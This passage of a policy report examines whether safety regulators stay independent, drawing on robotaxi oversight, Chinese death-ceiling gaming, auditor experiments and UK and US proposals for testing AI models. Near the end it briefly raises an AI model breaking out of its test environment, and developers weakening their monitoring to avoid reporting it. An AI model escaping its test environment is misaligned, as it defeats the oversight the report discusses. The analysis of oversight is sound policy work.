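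Tesla gained most from that change, because its cars account for most reports on driver assistance. Reuters found that Teslas were involved in 40 of the 45 fatal crashes that companies had reported by October 2024. Reuters also reported that Trump's transition team had recommended abolishing the reporting rule, which Tesla disliked. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump. The government weakened the rule but kept it, a smaller change than Tesla reportedly wanted.

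Musk was also leading the government's cost-cutting drive in February 2025, when NHTSA dismissed about 4% of its staff. Press reports said that the small office specialising in automated driving had lost nearly half its people. The cuts fell on recent hires and the office was new, so this doesn't prove that anyone targeted it. But the agency lost expertise just as it was promising faster exemptions, and more than a quarter of its workforce later left voluntarily.

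#### Investigations that went ahead

NHTSA kept investigating anyway:

- It kept open an investigation from October 2024 into 2.4 million Teslas, after crashes in poor visibility that included a pedestrian's death.
- In August 2025 it began examining why Tesla had reported some crashes months late.
- In October 2025 it opened a case on about 2.9 million Teslas, after 58 reports of their driver-assistance software breaking traffic laws, such as by running red lights.
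- The same month it began investigating Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, and Waymo recalled its software in December.

Musk and Trump had fallen out publicly in June 2025, so the later Tesla cases are weaker evidence of regulators' independence than they appear. Opening an investigation is also an early stage of enforcement, and Heitz and colleagues found that politically connected companies faced as many environmental investigations as others but lower penalties. A better test will be whether the Tesla cases end in recalls that match the evidence.

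States still compete for these companies. Tesla moved its headquarters to Texas in 2021 and launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, when the state required no permit. In California, where Tesla lacked a driverless permit, its ride service started with a human at the wheel. Hosting an industry does not always stop a state from adding checks, since Texas legislators passed a law requiring state authorisation in the month of the Austin launch.

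### How fast governments reversed course

Governments usually responded quickly when driverless cars failed conspicuously, although theory suggests that they will be slow to withdraw a permission once they have tied industrial hopes to it.

| Failure | Response | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Uber car kills a pedestrian, March 2018 | Arizona suspends Uber's testing | 8 |
| Cruise car drags a woman, October 2023 | California suspends Cruise's driverless permits | 22 |
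| Baidu cars stop across Wuhan, March 2026 | Baidu suspends its service in the city | 1 |
| Waymo cars enter a construction closure, November 2026 | California bars Waymo from freeways | 6 |

Even the slowest response came 11 days after the DMV received the full video, while US regulators let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying for more than four months after its first crash. Robotaxis were easier to stop because few jobs and no foreign orders depended on them, and passengers could take an ordinary taxi instead. They could become harder to stop as fleets grow. Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on surface streets, according to Popa, so suspending it entirely would now inconvenience many people.

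Officials reacted much more slowly to warnings that did not involve a serious injury. San Francisco's fire department had been reporting incidents for over a year when the CPUC voted.

### Are driverless cars safer than human drivers?

The most favourable evidence comes from Waymo. In a peer-reviewed 2025 study of 56.7 million miles without a human driver in four US cities, its researchers, Kusano and colleagues, found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas. Waymo's own later figures show a 91% reduction over 127 million miles, up to September 2025.

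Waymo chose the methods, but it can't easily hide serious crashes on public streets, and outsiders can check its reports to NHTSA. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo instead counted liability claims that other people brought. It found two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 26. This is probably the strongest support for Waymo's case because claimants have a strong incentive to report.

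It is too early to draw firm conclusions about deaths. US roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so 127 million miles would bring about 1.5 deaths at that rate. A fleet no safer than average would still have a 22% chance of no deaths over that distance. The national average is also only a rough guide, because city streets and freeways have different death rates.

Good results from one company are weak evidence about the others. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, Baidu reported 350 million km of automated driving, 240 million of them without a human on board, but distance alone is not evidence of safety. In 2025 Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its descriptions of robotaxi crashes confidential, so outsiders could count the crashes but not judge who had caused them. Regulators have sometimes helped companies keep such details secret. When someone requested Waymo's crash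 reports in 2021, California's DMV invited the company to seek a court order blocking their release, according to the Los Angeles Times.

Waymo's record also depends on where its cars drove. Nearly all the miles in its comparisons were on surface streets, because Waymo didn't open freeway rides to the public until November 2025. The construction-zone failures that led to California's ban happened on freeways, at higher speeds and with road workers nearby.

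## Which safeguards have kept safety review independent?

The best evidence supports making product inspectors' pay independent of their findings and having someone else recheck their work. Separating regulators from promoters has helped in some cases and made little difference in others. Publishing criteria and findings has measurable benefits, but researchers have mostly studied the effects on companies rather than on the officials who review them. None of this evidence is about AI.

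### Rewarding officials for fewer deaths

In 2004 China's central government gave every province a set of "death ceilings", each a limit on one kind of accidental death. Exceeding a ceiling hurt provincial officials' chances of promotion. Many provinces applied similar pressure to city officials through "no safety, no promotion" rules. Under these rules, the extra deaths at politically connected companies disappeared. China's official count of deaths at work and on the roads fell from about 137,000 in 2004 to about 72,000 in 2012, while its economy more than doubled.

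Officials can stay under a ceiling on deaths by preventing deaths or by not reporting them. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, looked for underreporting by comparing each province's reported deaths with its ceilings. Deaths in a given year depend heavily on luck, so a province with a ceiling of 500 should report 503 deaths about as often as 497. But in every category of death, far fewer provinces reported totals just above the ceiling than just below it, which Fisman and Wang consider suggestive of manipulation. Officials close to the limit could also have saved lives by shutting dangerous mines for the last weeks of the year, but that method seems too crude to produce such a sharp drop at the ceiling.

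Some of the improvement was probably real. Reported deaths fell more in provinces that also gave city officials safety incentives, and Fisman and Wang think incentives at different levels of government reinforced each other. But those city officials also had more reason to hide deaths.

A second study found similarly mixed evidence. Liu (2023), in *Where Are the Missing Dead?*, collected 13,350 accidents from 2000 to 2005 and compared affected provinces with a control group. Reported deaths outside road traffic fell by about 42% relative to the control group, while road deaths showed no clear change. This could be concealment, since a mine manager can hide a death more easily than anyone can hide a crash on a public highway. The decline could also be real, because local officials can close a mine but have little control over drivers.

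Higher authorities take more interest in accidents with more deaths, so officials might have reported three deaths as two. Liu found no rise in two-death accidents, which is evidence against such underreporting. The main result is weaker in monthly data, though, where the fall shrinks to about 16% and could be due to chance.

China's central government replaced local measurement of air pollution with automatic monitors (Greenstone, He, Jia and colleagues, 2022, *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*). Reported levels of one major pollutant immediately rose by 35%, presumably because local officials, who were responsible for the figures, had been understating them.

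In an interview with the American Economic Association, Fisman advised anyone designing incentives for safety inspectors to imagine being an inspector, and to expect inspectors both to improve safety and to manipulate the measure they are judged by. An AI regulator whose budget depended on keeping reported incidents low would have a reason to avoid learning about them.

### Paying the checkers differently

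An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a better incentive for pollution auditors. Before it, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. The auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit even when the true level was higher, much as the Chinese provinces did with their death counts.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, changed the arrangement for a random selection from 473 factories. The auditors for these factories had the following conditions:

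- The researchers assigned them to factories at random.
- They received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Other engineers repeated some of their measurements without warning.
- In the second year, they earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is unclear which mattered most. Still, this is the strongest evidence for any safeguard here, because the researchers assigned factories to the new system at random. The auditors were private companies, so a state could copy the system without creating a new agency.

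### Three ways to separate regulators from promoters

| Arrangement | Cost in coordination | Cost in expertise | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full split into two agencies | High: they must share information, and applicants deal with both | The regulator may lose contact with people who know the industry | Both still answer to the same president or minister |
| Internal wall between staff | Low | Low, since both sides can draw on the same specialists | A shared boss can overrule the reviewers, and staff can move across the wall |
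| Second body with its own veto | High: a product needs two approvals | High if both bodies need a full set of experts | Each body assumes that the other has checked |

The most thorough research on independence is about central banks. As Carrigan and Poole point out, inflation is a clear measure of whether a central bank is doing its job, and most regulators have no such measure. The temptation to interfere is also similar, because a politician may want lower interest rates before an election much as a minister wants an approval. Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. Part of the link with inflation may exist because countries that dislike inflation set up independent banks.

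Legal protection alone is not enough. In developing countries, Cukierman and colleagues (1992) found that inflation depended less on the central bank's legal independence than on how often the government replaced its governor. For a safety regulator, that makes dismissals a better warning sign than changes in the law.

A regulator's funding can also weaken its independence. Carrigan and Poole report that many researchers regard a regulator's own income, such as industry fees, as its most important protection from politicians. Some worry that this income makes the regulator dependent on the companies instead, but there is little evidence either way.

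The evidence for fully separating safety review from agencies with a stake in the industry is mixed. China's coal mines became deadlier when the provinces that collected their taxes also supervised their safety, but the US nuclear regulator kept many of its old habits after Congress separated it from the officials who promoted nuclear power.

Separating safety review from promotion within one agency is cheaper than creating a separate regulator, but more fragile. According to Carrigan and Poole, the physical distance between divisions and the mix of professions in an agency can strengthen or undermine its formal structure. Japan's nuclear safety agency was not independent in practice because its officials rotated through the ministry that promoted reactors. Review was more independent in the 2020 vaccine approvals, partly because the head of the FDA's vaccine centre left the programme that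 was paying for the vaccines.

A second review body helps most when the first has made a mistake. In June 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, on weak evidence that it helped patients. Medicare, the US insurance programme for the elderly, decided to pay for it only for patients in clinical trials, which kept it out of wide use. Medicare had its own experts and would have had to pay for the drug, so it had good reason to review the evidence again, but its decision took ten months.

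For AI, expertise is the main constraint. A country with one capable testing team would probably lose more by dividing it than it would gain in independence. It could instead keep the team together, place it outside the ministry that promotes the industry, and give the final decision to someone else.

### Does openness protect reviewers?

**Published criteria** seem to speed up approval. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2017) found that the first company to bring a new type of high-risk medical device to the FDA waited about seven months (34%) longer than companies that later brought similar ones. The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay, but approval was considerably faster once the FDA had published objective guidelines. The White House argues that it need not publish its AI framework, but secrecy may slow down the companies it wants to help.

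**Advisory committees** rarely stop an agency, but they make it obvious when the agency ignores them. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) compared the advice of the FDA's outside committees between 2008 and 2015 with the agency's decisions. The FDA departed from the advice in 22% of cases and was stricter than the committee in about three quarters of those, so the committees were not usually restraining an agency eager to approve. Aduhelm was an exception. None of the 11 advisers had voted that the evidence was sufficient, and three resigned after the FDA approved the drug. Their public vote is a large part of why outsiders noticed that something had gone wrong.

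Written reasons let outsiders check a decision, and publishing inspection findings also affects companies. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, found that a single press release about one employer's safety violations improved compliance at nearby workplaces as much as 210 inspections would have. Publicity can therefore make companies more careful with very little effort, but this is not evidence that it made inspectors more independent.

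**Court review** has corrected at least one agency that both promoted and regulated its industry. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission was breaking a new law by failing to weigh environmental damage properly when it licensed reactors. The commission had to rewrite its rules, which held up new licences for more than a year.

Courts protect companies from refusals better than they protect the public from careless approvals. A company that loses a licence can easily show harm, while a person who might be hurt by a badly tested product usually can't until an accident happens. If officials expect lawsuits over refusals but not over approvals, court review could make them more lenient. Court review is also slow. For example, Commerce lifted its June export controls on Anthropic's models before a customer's lawsuit could make progress.

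### Checks after approval

Good evidence supports inspecting businesses that are already operating. California's workplace safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection, which let Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compare them with similar workplaces it had not chosen. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* reports that inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The study found no sign that they lost jobs or sales, or closed more often.

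Independent accident investigators never approved the product, so they have no decision of their own to defend. Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, so it can criticise the department's aviation regulator, as it did after the ValuJet crash. But the board can only recommend changes, and the regulator can reject them, as it did before that crash.

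Incident reporting depends on trust in whoever receives the report. In 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding, but the warning had not reached other airlines. The FAA set up a confidential reporting system and soon handed it to NASA, because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. The system's effect on accidents is hard to measure because flying improved in many other ways at the same time.

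The power to suspend a product matters only if officials use it. California stopped Cruise's driverless cars within weeks, but the FAA, which had the same power, left the 737 MAX flying after its first crash. RAND, a US research organisation, similarly concludes from case studies of security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries that enforcement is essential, along with capable institutions, clear requirements and verification.

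### The UK committee's proposals for AI

The United Kingdom has plenty of expertise on AI safety but little power to act on it. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models, but only with developers' permission. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to a model before release nor any action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

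The committee identified ten gaps in the UK's rules. For five of them, there is at least some evidence from other industries:

| Gap | Closest evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| No independent verification of developers' safety claims | The auditors in Gujarat | Strong: an experiment, though on pollution |
| No required evidence of safety before release | The FDA's 2020 vaccine guidance | Moderate: one case, with much better trials than AI has |
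| No mandatory incident reporting | NASA's reports from pilots | Moderate: long experience, but no measured effect on accidents |
| No power to restrict or halt a model | Cruise's suspension and the delay over the 737 MAX | Moderate: the power worked only when officials used it |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Boeing's 2016 survey, in which 29% feared the consequences of reporting pressure | Good evidence of the problem, not of the remedy |

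The committee argues that these measures support growth because people will not adopt AI they do not trust. It also hopes that Britain can become a leading exporter of AI assurance (testing and verification services). But a government pursuing this goal would have an industrial interest in its auditors winning foreign customers, and strict auditors may win fewer.

Ministers have sent mixed signals. In September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the next month the government proposed a clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

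On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles for AI, including independent verification. He suggested that outside experts might work inside the companies' laboratories, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's report on the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. If he is right, the evaluator did not control what the public learned, despite having access.

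Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have models independently tested before release, arguing that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also said that managing the risks was "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). His position is compatible with Burnham's only if verification stays voluntary.

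Reynolds's worry is reasonable, because nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese, but it is a minister's argument rather than a finding. Past clashes between AI companies and regulators have mostly led to delays rather than permanent withdrawals. When Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI blocked the service there, made changes and returned within about a month. In 2025 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. But the EU is a much bigger market than Britain, so companies have more reason to meet its demands.

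Constantin also relays a *Guardian* report that officials fear a new regulator could make the AI Security Institute lose its early access to American models. That risk is a good reason for caution, but it also means that the institute depends on the companies it tests. It is not fully independent, whatever its staff want, because it could lose access by being strict.

### US proposals

Most American proposals respond to the secrecy of the White House's framework. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. Any restriction would require disclosure and could be challenged in court, and Congress might be able to override it. These rules would apply whichever law the president relied on, which would close the route Commerce took in June.

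These protections are good against a president who punishes a disliked company, but they do much less about one who clears a friend's model too easily. A company would have the right to reasons and a judge if the government held back its model, but nobody would have that right over a model cleared too quickly. Congress could reduce this imbalance by requiring written reasons for clearances as well. One project described in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would add independent assessment and published criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access.

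The *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, has a wider scope. Its full name includes "National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting". *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary by a non-lawyer, interprets the bill as requiring developers to report any loss of control of a model within 72 hours, even if nobody is hurt. On that reading, they would have to report a model that broke out of its test environment. Such near-miss reports are useful for the same reason as pilots' reports, but a developer could avoid filing them by monitoring its tests less closely. As with China's death ceilings, someone other than the developer would need to check the numbers.

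Another proposal would license private organisations to test models. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece by one of the idea's developers, argues that current state laws let companies assess themselves. Government bodies, including the Commerce Department's testing unit, would set the acceptable level of risk instead of the company. This is a sensible division of work, but the Commerce Department also promotes American AI.

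The Gujarat experiment suggests a second condition, that developers should not choose or pay their own testers. Independent funding may not be enough for AI, however. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* points out that outside auditors need data and computing power that the companies largely control, whereas a pollution auditor only needs access to the chimney. A law would have to guarantee AI auditors access to these resources as well as independent funding.

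### The cost of delay

The most serious objection to careful checks is that they keep useful products from people who need them. The best evidence comes from medicines. Philipson and colleagues estimate that faster US review after 1992 saved far more years of life than were lost to unsafe drugs. In AI, the main harm may be to security, since companies that defend hospitals or banks from hackers want the strongest model at least as soon as the attackers have it.

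This objection is strongest against a long wait before release. It is much weaker against inspections of products already in use, which in California reduced injuries without a detectable loss of jobs. Giving defenders early access also reduces the drawbacks of waiting, as long as the government chooses them by published criteria. Experience with medical devices suggests that part of any delay comes from companies not knowing what the regulator wants, a problem that can be fixed without reducing safety.

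For most AI models, it makes sense to keep the check before release short and put more effort into what happens afterwards. Open models are the main exception because nobody can recall them, so a few extra weeks of testing before release are worth more. The UK committee lists weak safeguards for irreversible releases as a separate gap.
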